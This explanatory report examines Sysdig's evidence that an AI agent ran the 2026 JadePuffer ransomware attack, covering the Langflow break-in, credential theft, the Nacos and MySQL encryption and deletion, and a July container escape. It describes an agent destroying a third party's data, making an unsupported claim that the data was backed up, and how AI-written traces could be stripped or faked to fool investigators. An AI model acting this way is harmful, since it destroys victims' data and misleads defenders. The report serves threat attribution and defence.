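# How Sysdig Concluded That an AI Agent Ran the JadePuffer Ransomware Attack

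## The attack, the claim and what Sysdig could see

Sysdig, which sells security software for cloud systems, gave the name JadePuffer to the operator of a June 2026 ransomware attack. The company's 1 July account, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), assessed the attack as the first documented case of ransomware in which a large language model drove the whole operation. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, qualified this in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, saying that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim.

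Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text and code in response to text. An LLM becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop, in which it issues an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, runs its actions and returns the results. In an attack on a remote computer, most of the agent's actions are payloads, which are pieces of code that the attacker sends to a compromised machine to run there.

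In each turn of the loop, the model would write a payload, the harness would send it, and the compromised machine would run it. The payload's output would then go back to the model, which would read it before writing the next payload. Anyone recording the compromised machine can therefore collect the payloads and time them, but the model, its instructions and the harness's logs stay on the attacker's side.

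Clark classes JadePuffer as an "agentic threat actor", Sysdig's term for an attacker whose attack capability comes from an AI agent rather than from a toolkit operated by a person. By August the company was tracking more than 100 of these, as he said in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), and this one stood out because it went well beyond the usual break-in and password theft. The name refers to the operator, but Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, complaining that second-hand reports were applying it to the LLM and overlooking the person. Clark also uses the name loosely when he writes of JadePuffer's "system prompt", the standing instructions that a harness gives a model.

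### The course of the attack

The attacker got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on top of LLMs. Langflow has a web address that accepts code to check it, and in unpatched versions anyone who can reach that address can run their own code on the server without logging in. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), a follow-up published on 20 July, notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already added this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its list of actively exploited flaws in May 2025. Langflow servers are attractive targets because they often hold passwords and access keys for other services, and their owners tend to set them up quickly and leave them exposed.

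Once inside, the attacker gathered information about the machine and searched it for access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, credentials for American and Chinese cloud providers, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. The attacker also copied Langflow's database, looked through it and deleted the copy. The attacker then scanned the internal network and found a MinIO server (a self-hosted file store) that still accepted its default password, listed the files stored there and fetched those whose names suggested credentials. To keep access to the Langflow host, the attacker set up a scheduled task to contact the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

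The real target was a separate server, also exposed to the internet, that ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that stores the settings other programs depend on. The attacker logged in to MySQL as root, the account with full privileges. Clark did not see anyone steal the root password from the victim's systems and does not know where it came from.

The attacker then targeted Nacos with a login bypass known since 2021, an access token forged with Nacos's default signing key, and a new administrator account written directly into its database. Login with the first version of that account failed, and 31 seconds later the attacker added a corrected one. The attacker then spent about eight minutes checking whether the database offered a way out of its container, the isolated environment in which it ran, and into the underlying machine. Clark does not report that the attacker found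 one.

One payload then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the original table and its history, and left a new table with a ransom demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later, a second payload rewrote the demand to include the exact number of encrypted items. The attacker later deleted whole databases. According to a comment in the code, their contents were already safe on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

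Paying the ransom would probably not have helped the victim. The payload generated a random encryption key, printed it once and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data. However, an agent's harness collects printed output, so a copy of the key may have survived in logs that Sysdig could not see. Still, nothing in the code suggests that anyone had planned for decryption.

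CyberScoop dates the attack to late June 2026. Clark's report gives clock times for the important moments but no calendar dates. It mentions sessions "weeks apart", so the operator had probably visited the Langflow host before the day of the destruction. The report counts more than 600 distinct payloads, and Clark put the number at 600 to 800 on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. His colleague Crystal Morin said there that the extortion part, from the attack on the production database to its destruction, took about 30 minutes. Clark stresses that none of the techniques was new. He claims the attack was a first because an AI agent chose and combined them.

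### Where Sysdig stood

The attacker sent every payload through the Langflow vulnerability, including those aimed at the database server, and Sysdig read them there. Clark also reports the results of some payloads (one login returned no access token, and one attempt to delete a database failed), so the recording must have included at least some of the responses. The recording is detailed, but it covers only one machine. Clark doesn't describe any examination of the database server itself, and the figure of 1,342 items appears in the attacker's revised ransom note.

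Clark says he could not see the system prompt or the agent's configuration. Sysdig therefore could not tell whether the operator had typed in the database server's address or left the agent to find it, whether anyone was watching the session, or which model was running. Press coverage has caused some confusion about the model. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models at work, then mentions the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. According to Clark's report, the attacker searched for those keys on the Langflow host, so they do not identify the model that did the searching.

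How did Sysdig come to have such a good recording of somebody's compromised server? The likely answer is that the Langflow host was a honeypot, a decoy system that its owner builds to be attacked in order to record what attackers do. Sysdig has not said this about the JadePuffer host in either of its reports or on the podcast. The case for it is circumstantial, though fairly strong:

- Clark writes that a stolen credentials file landed "inside the jail" and that the system logged it as "a captured artifact". A jail, in this sense, is a confined environment that keeps a program away from the rest of a machine.
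- On the podcast he said that "we were able to seed that system" with hidden text for an LLM to find. A security company does not ordinarily get to do that on a stranger's server.
- The attacker came back in July to what Clark calls "the same Langflow instance" and got in through the same flaw, after Sysdig had published a report on the first attack. An ordinary owner would have patched the server or taken it down.
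- Sysdig runs decoys of just this kind. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a fleet of honeypots with vulnerable copies of Langflow, which the company put up across several cloud providers in March to study a different flaw.

A customer's server under Sysdig's monitoring would explain the recording, but it fits the planted text and the server being open to attack in July much less well. If the host was a decoy, the evidence about the attacker's behaviour is stronger, because Sysdig controlled what was on the machine and could record it closely. The evidence of harm at that first stage is weaker, though, since some or all of the "stolen" credentials there may have been bait. Clark, however, calls the database server a third party's production system and blacks out the names of its databases, and nothing in his account suggests that it was staged.

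Sysdig has not named the victim, and no victim, hosting company or second security firm appears to have published its own evidence. The outside accounts from July all rely on Sysdig's report. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) retells the stages of the attack and attributes the finding to Sysdig throughout. Walton, at Expel, interprets the same material and takes the unsaved key and the doubtful Bitcoin address as signs of an amateur operator. The facts of the attack, as well as their interpretation, therefore rest for now on one company, which sells products for detecting such intrusions. Relying on one company is common in this field, where victims rarely want publicity, but it means that nobody outside Sysdig has been able to check the conclusion against the full set of payloads.

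### Four explanations for the same record

More than one kind of attacker could produce the same log of payloads arriving at a server. Four explanations cover most of the possibilities, and they differ in who or what chose each step.

| Explanation | Who or what chose the steps | What one would expect to find on the attacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The program's author, in advance | The same payloads in the same order wherever conditions are the same; fallbacks only for failures the author foresaw; no reaction to the meaning of unfamiliar text |
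| Human with AI-written code | A person, during the attack | Code in an LLM's style, with gaps long enough for someone to read the output, ask for new code and send it |
| Supervised agent | An agent, while a person approved or redirected it | Bursts of quick payloads, each fitted to the last result, perhaps with waits or abrupt changes of aim between them |
| Autonomous agent | An agent, after a person had set it up and started it | Quick, fitted payloads from beginning to end, and no wait or change of aim that takes a person to explain |

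Sysdig's honeypots caught an obvious fixed script in March. Within about 35 minutes, four internet addresses sent the decoys identical code with only the return address changed, and the requests carried the name of a scanning tool. A script with many branches is harder to tell from an agent. The hosts of AI Security Table's *Make No Mistakes*, a podcast by security practitioners, asked whether a capable script could have produced the evidence in the JadePuffer report. In principle a script can contain any fallback that its author thought of, and it can run one faster than an LLM can write a line of code, so speed is no argument against a script. Comments in an LLM's style are weak evidence too, because the author may have had an LLM write the script beforehand. But a script cannot easily repair a failure that nobody anticipated, or use information that exists only in the meaning of a sentence.

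Speed is evidence against the possibility that a human ran the attack using AI-written code. A person has to read each error, decide what it means, get new code and send it, which limits how quickly they can repeat the process. Exactly how quickly is less certain, because a person using a coding assistant doesn't have to type the code. Someone who sends whatever the assistant proposes without reading it is effectively letting an agent run the attack.

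Supervised and autonomous agents are the hardest pair to tell apart from the target's side, because a person's approval leaves no mark on the attacked machine. A pause may mean that someone was thinking, or only that the model was slow or the network congested. If a person watched the whole attack without stepping in, the record would be the same as if nobody had watched. This limit applies to all target-side evidence, meaning whatever investigators can record on the attacked machines without access to the attacker's model, instructions or logs. An operator might also mix approaches, for example by giving an agent a root password and a ready-made script for one stage and leaving the rest to the model.

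### Sysdig's evidence

Clark rests his assessment on four lines of evidence, which he calls independent:

1. The payloads were full of plain-language comments explaining why each step came next, which LLMs produce by default and people seldom bother to write in throwaway code.
2. When a step failed, the attacker corrected the specific cause at a speed that Clark thinks no person could match, most precisely in the 31-second repair of the administrator account.
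3. The attacker acted on planted text, words that an investigator places in a system's files or responses to see whether whatever reads them understands them, and did so in sessions weeks apart.
4. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a stock example from developer documentation, which an LLM could have reproduced from its training data, although the address is also a live wallet and Clark leaves open whether the operator controlled it.

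Clark also cites the number of purposeful payloads in a short time. Each of the four lines of evidence concerns a different feature of the attack, so an innocent explanation for one would not rule out the others. But all four come from Sysdig's own recording, so they are not independent observations. The fast repair is evidence mainly against a person choosing each step, while the planted text is evidence mainly against a script. By 20 July, Clark was restating the case for autonomy with the comments, the repairs and the planted text, and no longer cited the Bitcoin address.

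## What the attacker's own text reveals: code comments and the ransom demand

The attacker left comments and printed messages inside the payloads, and a ransom note in the victim's database. Comments are notes that programmers write in code for people to read, and the computer skips them. Clark describes the JadePuffer payloads as "saturated" with such commentary, which is the first reason he gives for thinking that an LLM was driving the attack.

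### Comments in throwaway code

Clark relies on a few passages. Before deleting the victim's databases, the attacker listed the targets under the comment "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI means return on investment). The list included databases for customers, users and invitations. A payload also printed a remark at this stage that one database was the largest and should go too. Earlier, after looking for a way out of the database's container, the attacker had deleted a test table, written a small file to the server and printed a message that the "cleanup marker" was in place. Clark interprets the marker as an agent's signal that it had finished one task and was ready for the next, and he thinks it would be out of place in a fixed script written by a person.

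The marker is weak evidence. Ordinary scripts often create small files to mark completed steps for later runs. Clark doesn't report that anything checked for this file afterwards, and an agent would hardly have needed it, because the printed message contained the same information. Creating the file was also an odd way to clean up, since it left another trace on the server.

The comments are better evidence, but the published material makes it hard to judge how much better. Clark's report includes nine pieces of Python from the attack, and four of them have no comments, although he may have shortened them for publication. Nearly all the comments in the other five label a step, such as creating the new administrator or testing whether the database can write a file. Only the remark about return on investment comes close to giving a reason. Several of the payloads Clark prints run to ten lines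 or more, though he calls the payloads "one-liners", which suggests commands too short for anyone to annotate. People do sometimes label the parts of a script of ten lines or more.

Clark is probably right that people seldom write comments in throwaway code, but the claim rests on the experience of Sysdig's analysts. He doesn't say what share of the 600-odd payloads contained comments, and Sysdig has published no comparison with payloads from attackers known to be human, which its honeypots have presumably collected in large numbers.

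The content of the messages is more informative than their presence. The payload's fixed wording included the name of the largest database, so whoever or whatever wrote that payload already knew how big the databases were. A comment in the payload that repaired the administrator account mentions a "proper hash" (the scrambled form in which a system stores a password), which makes most sense if an earlier hash had failed. Both passages suggest that the attacker was writing code during the attack, in response to earlier results, which counts against a fixed script. The remark about the largest database is less conclusive, because the attacker arrived with a root password of unknown origin and may have explored the server earlier.

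Some of the wording may also have come from the operator, because LLMs often repeat phrases from their instructions. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) describes attackers who persuaded models to write exploits by presenting the work as a security competition. The catalogue number of the flaw they had asked about then appeared in command headers, passwords and log entries. If JadePuffer's operator had told the agent to go after high-ROI targets, the comment would reflect the operator's priorities rather than the model's judgement. Sysdig cannot check this without the system prompt.

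### Who wrote the code and who ran the attack

Even if an LLM wrote every payload, a person could still have decided to send them. A person can describe the next step to a coding assistant, get back a commented script and send it with the comments still in it. The comments would look the same if an agent had written and sent the script by itself.

Comments in an LLM's style are evidence against a person having typed the code by hand, because they would be much less likely in that case. They do little to show who chose the steps of the attack, because they are about equally likely whether that was a person, a supervised agent or an autonomous agent.

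Sysdig's Morin calls annotations one of the most obvious ways to tell LLM-generated code from human-written attacks, at least for investigators who have the payloads. But she uses other signs to tell an agentic threat actor from a person prompting an LLM. She argues that a person in the loop leaves breaks in the timeline, and that changes in that person's prompts show up as changes in the scripts. In August, the host of the Microsoft podcast asked Clark and Morin how they had determined that an agent was at work. They cited the volume of activity, the planted text and the speed of the repairs, but not the code comments.

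Criminals had already used AI-written code in a ransomware attack that investigators attributed to a human group. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, which the malware catalogue Malpedia dates to 12 March 2026, describes a script that IBM found on an infected server and named Slopoly. The attackers belonged to Hive0163, a group that makes money by stealing and encrypting data. They broke in by tricking someone into running a malicious command, then installed two of the group's established backdoors (programs that give an intruder continuing access) before adding Slopoly, a new one.

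IBM concluded that an LLM had probably written Slopoly. The signs were much like those in the JadePuffer payloads:

- The script had extensive comments, logging and error handling, and its variables had accurate names.
- It contained a function that nothing used, perhaps a leftover from repeated rounds of revision with an LLM.
- A comment described it as "polymorphic", a term for malware that rewrites its own code to avoid detection, but Slopoly could do nothing of the kind.

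Every 50 seconds, the script checked the attackers' server for a new command, ran whatever it received and returned the output. It made no decisions about the attack. IBM classes the case as AI-driven malware development. It treats agentic AI as a separate and later stage, in which models make decisions during the attack.

Hive0163 kept access to the server through Slopoly for more than a week, but IBM could not recover the group's commands. The evidence that people were running the attack must therefore come mainly from what IBM knows about Hive0163 and its tools. An agent could in principle have sent commands through the same backdoor, and Slopoly's comments would have been the same.

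The comments in JadePuffer's payloads are better evidence of an LLM author than those in Slopoly, which helps Sysdig's case, but they are no better as evidence of who was in charge. Slopoly was a tool for repeated use, and programmers have good reason to annotate code that they or their colleagues will come back to. Most JadePuffer payloads ran once, so comments in them are harder to explain as a human habit.

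Attackers can also easily remove comments. An operator can tell the model to leave them out, or have the harness strip them before sending a payload. Compiling a program into machine code also discards them. IBM warns that LLM authorship is much harder to spot in compiled malware than in scripts like Slopoly. Clark had the same difficulty with the compiled ransomware that JadePuffer's operator brought in July. He said on the podcast that he thought the operator had probably used AI to build it, but he would not assert this because it is so hard to tell.

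An attacker could also fake comments. Writing about the traces of the security-competition trick, Morin asks how long it will be before attackers learn to falsify AI artifacts to mislead defenders, and the concern applies equally to comments. A person could try to pass off a manual attack as an agent's work by asking an LLM to annotate every command. This would mislead investigators about who ran the attack more than about whether the attacker used an LLM, because the easiest way to fake an LLM's comments is to have an LLM write them. Nothing suggests that JadePuffer's operator tried this, and it is hard to see what the operator would have gained.

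### The Bitcoin address

The stock Bitcoin address in the ransom note is easy to find. Bitcoin Wiki's *Invoice address* uses it as an example of the type of address that begins with a 3, and so does Bitcoin Design, a guide for people who build Bitcoin software. An LLM that had to fill in a payment line but had no address to use might well produce this one.

The address has also seen plenty of real use. Clark found 737 confirmed transactions and about 46 bitcoin received over its history. Its balance was zero because someone had moved every deposit on immediately. He offers two interpretations:

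- The LLM made up the payment details from its training data, and the wallet belongs to an unrelated person who collects whatever strangers send to a well-known example.
- The operator gave the agent a real wallet address, which happens to be the one in the documentation.

Without the system prompt, Clark could not choose between them. The blockchain, Bitcoin's public record of transactions, is not much help either. According to Bitcoin Wiki, an address is only a destination for payments, and its apparent "balance" doesn't show whether the recipient still has the money. The immediate transfers suggest an automatic process, which might be run by someone collecting stray payments, a criminal, or an exchange that routinely empties its customers' deposit addresses. Clark gives lifetime totals for the address but no dates, so his report can't be used to check whether anything changed around the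 time of the attack.

The second interpretation is less plausible than it sounds. An address of this type encodes a 160-bit number, which allows about 10^48 possibilities, so a new wallet would not match a published example by chance. To control the wallet, the operator would have to be someone who can spend from the address used in the documentation. That is possible, but it is a much more specific claim than saying that an operator supplied a wallet.

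Clark leaves out another possibility, that a person supplied the example address without controlling it. People copy addresses from documentation too. In July, *BIP321* (fametrano, 2026) proposed a warning for one of Bitcoin's technical documents because some of its example addresses can receive real money. According to the proposal, users of an earlier version had copied payment links straight from the document and reported wallet faults when the links failed. JadePuffer's operator could have made a similar mistake, or put a placeholder into the agent's instructions and forgotten to replace it.

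An unusable Bitcoin address in an AI-written ransom note may come from the prompt rather than from the model. In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used an LLM to write its attack scripts. It was a proof of concept from an academic study, according to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*. Its prompt already contained a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator.

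Clark also mentions that the ransom note's email address appeared in no threat-intelligence database or victim forum, and that the name of the table containing the note matched no known family of MySQL ransomware. An LLM might have invented both, but a newcomer could also have chosen them. The email address turned up again in July, so the operator probably supplied it or at least controlled it. The July note, which Clark reproduces in his follow-up, contains instructions to write for payment details but no Bitcoin address. (Morin said on the podcast that both notes had the same wallet, which doesn't match the published text.) Perhaps the operator gave the agent an email address in June but no wallet, and the model supplied one itself. This would explain why the note combined a real contact with a textbook payment address, but a forgotten placeholder would explain it equally well.

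The address is therefore poor support for Sysdig's conclusion. Clark's own heading for it is "An unresolved payment-address question". If the operator supplied the address, it is not evidence that an LLM was involved. Even if the model supplied it, a person could have been directing the attack and pasted in the note without checking it. By 20 July Clark had stopped using the address as evidence, and Sysdig's case is only slightly weaker without it.

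### The lost key

Failing to save the encryption key is a stranger mistake, because the attacker has nothing to sell without it. The payload joined two random 16-byte identifiers to make a 32-byte key, which is the right length for AES-256, the version of the AES encryption standard that the ransom note mentions. But MySQL's encryption function uses 128-bit AES unless an administrator has changed the setting, so Clark thinks the note may have overstated the encryption, though this made no practical difference to the victim. The discrepancy looks more like a mistake than a boast, since the code does generate a key of the length that AES-256 requires.

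WatchGuard, another security company, describes the attack as effectively a wiper (malware that permanently destroys data) or pseudo-ransomware. Anyone with the key could reverse the encryption, so the data can be recovered only if a copy of the key survived.

Clark's own account gives some reason to think that one did. When an earlier payload fetched a file of credentials from the MinIO server and printed it, the full contents appeared on what Clark calls JadePuffer's terminal. The attacker normally got results back by printing them, so the key probably reached the attacker too. The attacker could still have lost it later if the harness kept no log or nobody checked it.

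Copies of the key may also have existed elsewhere. The payload ran on the Langflow host, which Sysdig was recording, so Sysdig may have captured the key, but Clark doesn't say whether it did. The instruction that encrypted the table also contained the key, so a database server that logged every query would have recorded it. MySQL leaves that kind of logging off by default. A copy of the key would not have brought back the databases that the attacker later deleted.

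The published code has the comment "printed once; never stored or sent" next to the line that prints the key. Sysdig probably added this to explain the code to its readers. If the attacker wrote it, the payload's author knew that the key would be lost and carried on anyway, which would suggest deliberate destruction.

The operator's July ransomware handled its keys properly. It encrypted each encryption key with a public key, so only the holder of the matching private key, presumably the operator, could recover it. The operator evidently wanted to be able to offer decryption by then, and the June failure seems more likely to have been a mistake than a plan. Sysdig had published its account of the lost key before the July attack, so the operator may have learned of the problem there.

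### The claimed backup

The claim that the data was "already backed up" comes from the comment about high-ROI databases. That comment also gave the other server's internet address, which appears nowhere else in the recording. Clark treats the backup claim as the agent's own assertion, and he writes in his July report that neither attack left evidence of data being copied out.

Sysdig has not been entirely consistent about this. Its first report lists the machine among the technical indicators as an "exfil / staging server", and in his interview with CyberScoop, Clark spoke of "the staging server used for the stolen data". In both cases, Sysdig treated the comment as true. The operator may well have set up such a server and included its address in the agent's instructions. That would explain how a specific address got into the code, but it would not show that any data reached the server.

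Someone could still have copied the data without Sysdig recording it. Sysdig recorded what passed through the Langflow host, but the database server was itself exposed to the internet and the attacker had its root password, so a direct connection to it would have left no trace in the recording. The word "already" may refer to a copy made earlier, perhaps when the operator obtained the password, or the model may have planned a backup and then written as though it had made one.

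A deliberate lie is less likely. A false claim in a ransom note can frighten a victim into paying, but this claim was in a comment inside a payload that ran on a different machine, where the victim would probably never see it. The attacker did have an obvious reason to exaggerate in the ransom note. In the first version, the attacker claimed to have encrypted customer data and personal information along with the Nacos settings, but the payload that left the note had encrypted only the settings.

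Clark suggests that defenders can use agents' comments to learn what an attacker is trying to do. The backup comment is reasonable evidence that whoever or whatever wrote the payload considered the databases safe to delete, but it is very poor evidence of where the data went.

### An unattended agent or a careless person

Aaron Walton, the Expel analyst whom Scholes quotes, blames the unsaved key and the doubtful Bitcoin address on an amateurish operator. This is compatible with Sysdig's account, because leaving an agent to work alone is one way an operator can be careless. The mistakes would look the same if an inexperienced attacker had asked a coding assistant for ransomware and run it without reading it. They are evidence that nobody competent reviewed the work, but they don't establish whether a person was choosing the steps.

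The attacker quickly revised the ransom note to give the exact number of encrypted items, which is a little more evidence. A person who cared enough to correct the number would probably also have checked the payment address, since the money depended on it. An agent told to leave a convincing note might well improve the number without ever questioning the address. If the operator didn't control the wallet, the revision is therefore some evidence that no person was reading the text closely. It is much weaker evidence against a person having approved an agent's steps without reading them, or having looked at the address without recognising it as an example.

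## Failures and repairs: the timing evidence from June and July

The time between payloads limits how much a person could have done from one to the next. That makes it more useful than an LLM's style in the code, which doesn't show who decided to run it. Clark considers the repair of a failed administrator login the most precise evidence of autonomy in the attack.

### The failed login

With full access to the database behind Nacos, the attacker could create an administrator account by writing a username and the hash of a password into it. Clark gives the time of each step:

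| Time (UTC) | Seconds since the last step | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | – | Created the account, using a separate Python process to compute the hash |
| 19:34:36 | 12 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | 12 | Tried Nacos's default username and password, and computed a hash for a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | 19 | Sent a 15-line payload that deleted the account and created it again, computing the hash in a different way |
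| 19:35:18 | 11 | Logged in |

The well-known 31-second figure is the time from the failed login to the corrected payload. The attacker sent another payload in between, so that interval covers two turns, of 12 and 19 seconds. The whole sequence took 54 seconds.

The first payload started a second copy of Python to compute the hash and collected whatever it printed. Clark's possible explanation for the failure is that this copy couldn't use bcrypt, the hashing tool it needed. In that case, it would have printed nothing, and the attacker would have stored a blank hash that no password could match. The corrected payload computed the hash inside the program that was already running.

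The successful login doesn't prove this diagnosis, because the attacker changed the password as well as the hashing method. The first password ended in the symbol #, and the second contained only letters and digits. Browsers and other programs don't send the part of a web address from a # onwards to the server. If the attacker put the first password in the address of the login request without encoding it, Nacos would have received an incomplete password, and changing the password alone would have fixed the login. Clark doesn't print the login request, so readers can't rule this out.

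There is better evidence that the attacker at least suspected the hash. Besides the comment about a "proper hash", the corrected payload printed bcrypt's version number, which is a way to confirm that bcrypt had loaded. The suspicion might have arisen from the middle payload, which computed its hash the same way as the first. If that method was broken, the result would have been blank again, and this time the attacker may have looked at it. That would make the repair more ordinary debugging than Clark implies. He also says that the middle payload tested two possible causes at once, but trying the default login could just have been another attempt to get in.

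Clark makes a good case that the attacker was reacting to the failure, which matters more than whether the diagnosis was right. The corrected payload removed and rebuilt the account that the first payload had created. But Clark also writes that this happened "without human intervention", which nobody could have observed from the Langflow host.

### Too fast to type, too slow for a script

The part of the corrected payload that Clark prints has about 450 characters, not counting comments. A person would have to type about 175 words a minute to enter it in the 31 seconds the repair took, with no time left to read or think. The attacker also wrote and sent the middle payload in that time.

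On the Microsoft podcast with Clark, Morin went further and exaggerated, saying that a person couldn't even understand a problem in 31 seconds. An experienced administrator who saw a blank hash might recognise the fault almost at once. Much of the repair also repeats lines from the first payload, so a person could have edited the old code, though doing so that quickly would still have been remarkable.

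A person with a coding assistant and a well-arranged set of tools could paste in an error, wait a few seconds for new code and send it unread, all within 12 to 19 seconds. It's possible to do this four times in a row, but hard to believe that someone did it for hundreds of payloads.

Scripts can act quickly. *22 Seconds to Compromise* (Jiminez, 2026) describes an attacker who logged in to a honeypot in May and, with "no hesitation", installed a key for future access, changed the main password, tried to remove access restrictions and surveyed the system, all in 22 seconds. As far as anyone can tell, no AI agent was involved. The same internet address came back every few minutes that day and ran the same commands in the same order with the same timing. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that the fastest criminal "breakout" of 2025, meaning the move from the first compromised machine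 to another one, took 27 seconds.

The JadePuffer repair was rather slow for a script. A program with a built-in fallback would normally try it within a fraction of a second of the first failure. It would not take 12 seconds and then 19 unless its author had added delays or the servers were slow to respond. An LLM needs about that long to read a result and write the next piece of code. Clark acknowledged on the podcast that LLMs are "kind of slow in some ways".

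The gaps also vary as one would expect if an LLM were writing the code. The 19-second gap came before the 15-line repair, while the two login attempts, which need much less code, took 12 and 11 seconds. Four gaps are too few to establish a pattern, and Clark doesn't say how long the servers took to answer. Still, gaps that are too short for a typist and strangely long for a script are better evidence of an LLM than speed alone, and Sysdig's argument uses only speed.

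### The other repairs in June

Clark describes three more occasions on which the attacker changed course after a failure:

- The attacker asked the MinIO file store for a list in JSON, a common data format, and received it in another format, XML. The next payload read XML.
- The attacker tried to forge a Nacos access token with the default signing key, got back the message "custom secret in use", and gave up on forgery.
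- An attempt to delete a database failed because a second database contained records that depended on it. The next payload switched off the check that protects such links, deleted the database and switched the check back on.

He argues that each change suited the particular failure. A generic retry would resend the same request or move on to the next item in a list, whatever had gone wrong.

The abandoned forgery is the weakest of the three, because any script can abandon a method that fails. It's also unclear where the message came from. A server that rejects a forged token doesn't usually report that the key has been changed, so the wording may have been the attacker's own label for a failed attempt. If so, the payload's author, human or AI, had foreseen the failure.

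The database deletion looks more like a diagnosis, but Clark's account of it has some problems. He writes that the first attempt failed "silently", which would mean the attacker had no error message to interpret and had to guess the cause or find it some other way. He also writes that the next payload contained the fix, but on the podcast he remembered the attacker trying "different things" to get around the obstacle. Several attempts would look less like diagnosis and more like the trial and error he described elsewhere on the podcast, when he said that LLMs have no problem going down wrong paths.

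All three fixes are also well known. MinIO copies Amazon's storage service, which sends lists in XML. Switching off that check is the usual fix for a blocked deletion. A programmer could have built both of these fixes into a script.

A programmer probably wouldn't have built these repairs in as fallbacks. Someone who knew that the file store would return XML would have written code for XML from the start. Someone who expected linked databases would have switched off the check before the first attempt, since doing so has no drawback. Likewise with the login, someone who foresaw trouble with a separate Python process would not have started one. The mistakes, at least as much as the repairs, therefore suggest that the attacker was writing code during the attack, from good general knowledge but without having tested it against these systems. That fits an LLM well. It also fits a person using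 an LLM, except where the timing rules that out, and Clark gives no times for these three repairs.

A few months earlier, investigators might have taken successful repairs as a sign of human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists failure to recover from simple errors without human help among the reasons autonomous attacks remained limited. It adds that AI systems often lost track of what they had done, and that nobody had reported one carrying out a complete attack in the real world. The studies behind those statements tested older models, so they are poor evidence of what an agent could do in June, but they explain why Sysdig emphasized an agent fixing its own login.

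### The return in July

JadePuffer's operator returned to the same Langflow host within days of Sysdig's first report, which is dated 1 July. The return was probably on 3 July, although Clark's wording could also mean that the report came out that day. The attacker again searched for credentials and tried them on internal services, then tried and failed to download a finished piece of ransomware from the operator's server.

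Langflow was running in a container. Over about five and a half minutes, the attacker then wrote a series of scripts to get the ransomware running on the host machine. Clark says each script corrected a specific failure in the previous one, and he compares the process to the 31-second repair.

His figures are slightly inconsistent. He puts the time at five minutes and 24 seconds, but the first and last entries in his own table, 12:07:01 and 12:12:28, are five minutes and 27 seconds apart. He counts six scripts, while the table lists seven versions of five differently named files. These discrepancies matter little. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* repeats the figures from his text without comment.

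It is harder to check whether each version corrected a failure. The table lists what changed, but Clark doesn't publish the errors that prompted the changes. One correction is easy to recognise because an early script contained a guessed value and a later one looked up the real value, keeping the guess in case the lookup failed. Other changes look more like redesigns, which an agent or a person might make to tidy the code or switch to a different approach.

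The failed download is a poor example of accurate diagnosis. Sysdig's researchers later found the ransomware on the operator's server under a name that began with a dot. The attacker had requested the name without the dot, and when the researchers tried that name, they got an error saying that no such file existed. If the server was set up the same way during the attack, adding the dot would have fixed the download. The attacker could have found the correct name by requesting the server's file list. Instead, the attacker spent more than five minutes on scripts to copy the ransomware out of the container, although by Clark's account it had never reached the container.

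Perhaps a later download succeeded and Clark left it out. He calls the end result a "working" escape, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker ran the encryption on the underlying machine. But the last script was supposed to count the encrypted files as a check, and Clark doesn't give the count. On the podcast he said only that the attacker "tried to run" the ransomware, and that there were no AI models on the system for it to find. If the host was a decoy, as seems likely, it may have simulated some of the responses the attacker was reacting to.

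The July episode therefore supports part of Sysdig's case. The attacker quickly wrote a lot of new code in response to what happened on the host, which a fixed script would not do. But the episode weakens the claim that the agent understood its failures. It also doesn't independently confirm the June findings, since the operator, the host and the observer were the same as in June.

Somebody put the file on the server under one name, but the request for it used another. This mismatch may reflect a division of labour. An operator who prepared the server and then told an agent roughly what to fetch could easily have caused it, but so could one person who misremembered the name.

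### ENCFORGE and the person behind it

The ransomware, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE, was much more polished than anything the attacker used in June. It was a compiled program that encrypted about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, the datasets used to train them and the databases in which AI applications look up text. Clark estimates that replacing one production model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000. The program's built-in instructions use two AI model formats as their example of file types an operator might add, so the targeting was deliberate.

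Other features suggest a program intended for repeated use. ENCFORGE only scans for files unless the operator tells it to encrypt them. It can resume after an interruption without encrypting the same file twice, and it comes with a separate tool for generating keys. The version Sysdig recovered was for Linux but contained working code for disabling recovery on Windows, so the developer was evidently building for both. The attacker also labelled the run with a task name, and Clark infers from this that it was part of a wider campaign. In early July he had told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not seen operations against other victims.

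Clark links the two attacks mainly through the ransom note's email address, which was the same in both. An impostor could have copied the address from Sysdig's first report, but would have had little to gain by sending victims to somebody else's mailbox. Clark also lists the same source IP address, 45.131.66.106, for both attacks. He treats this as secondary, although it is arguably harder to imitate, because an impostor would have needed control of the machine at that address to receive results from the Langflow host. Since both addresses match, it is safe to assume that the same operator was behind both attacks, though the operator may have used a different model or harness in July.

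Nobody outside the operation knows who built ENCFORGE. It doesn't look like the work of an amateur, though Walton, quoted by Scholes, thought an amateur was behind the June attack. The operator may have bought it, got help from a more capable partner or, as Clark suspects, had an LLM write it.

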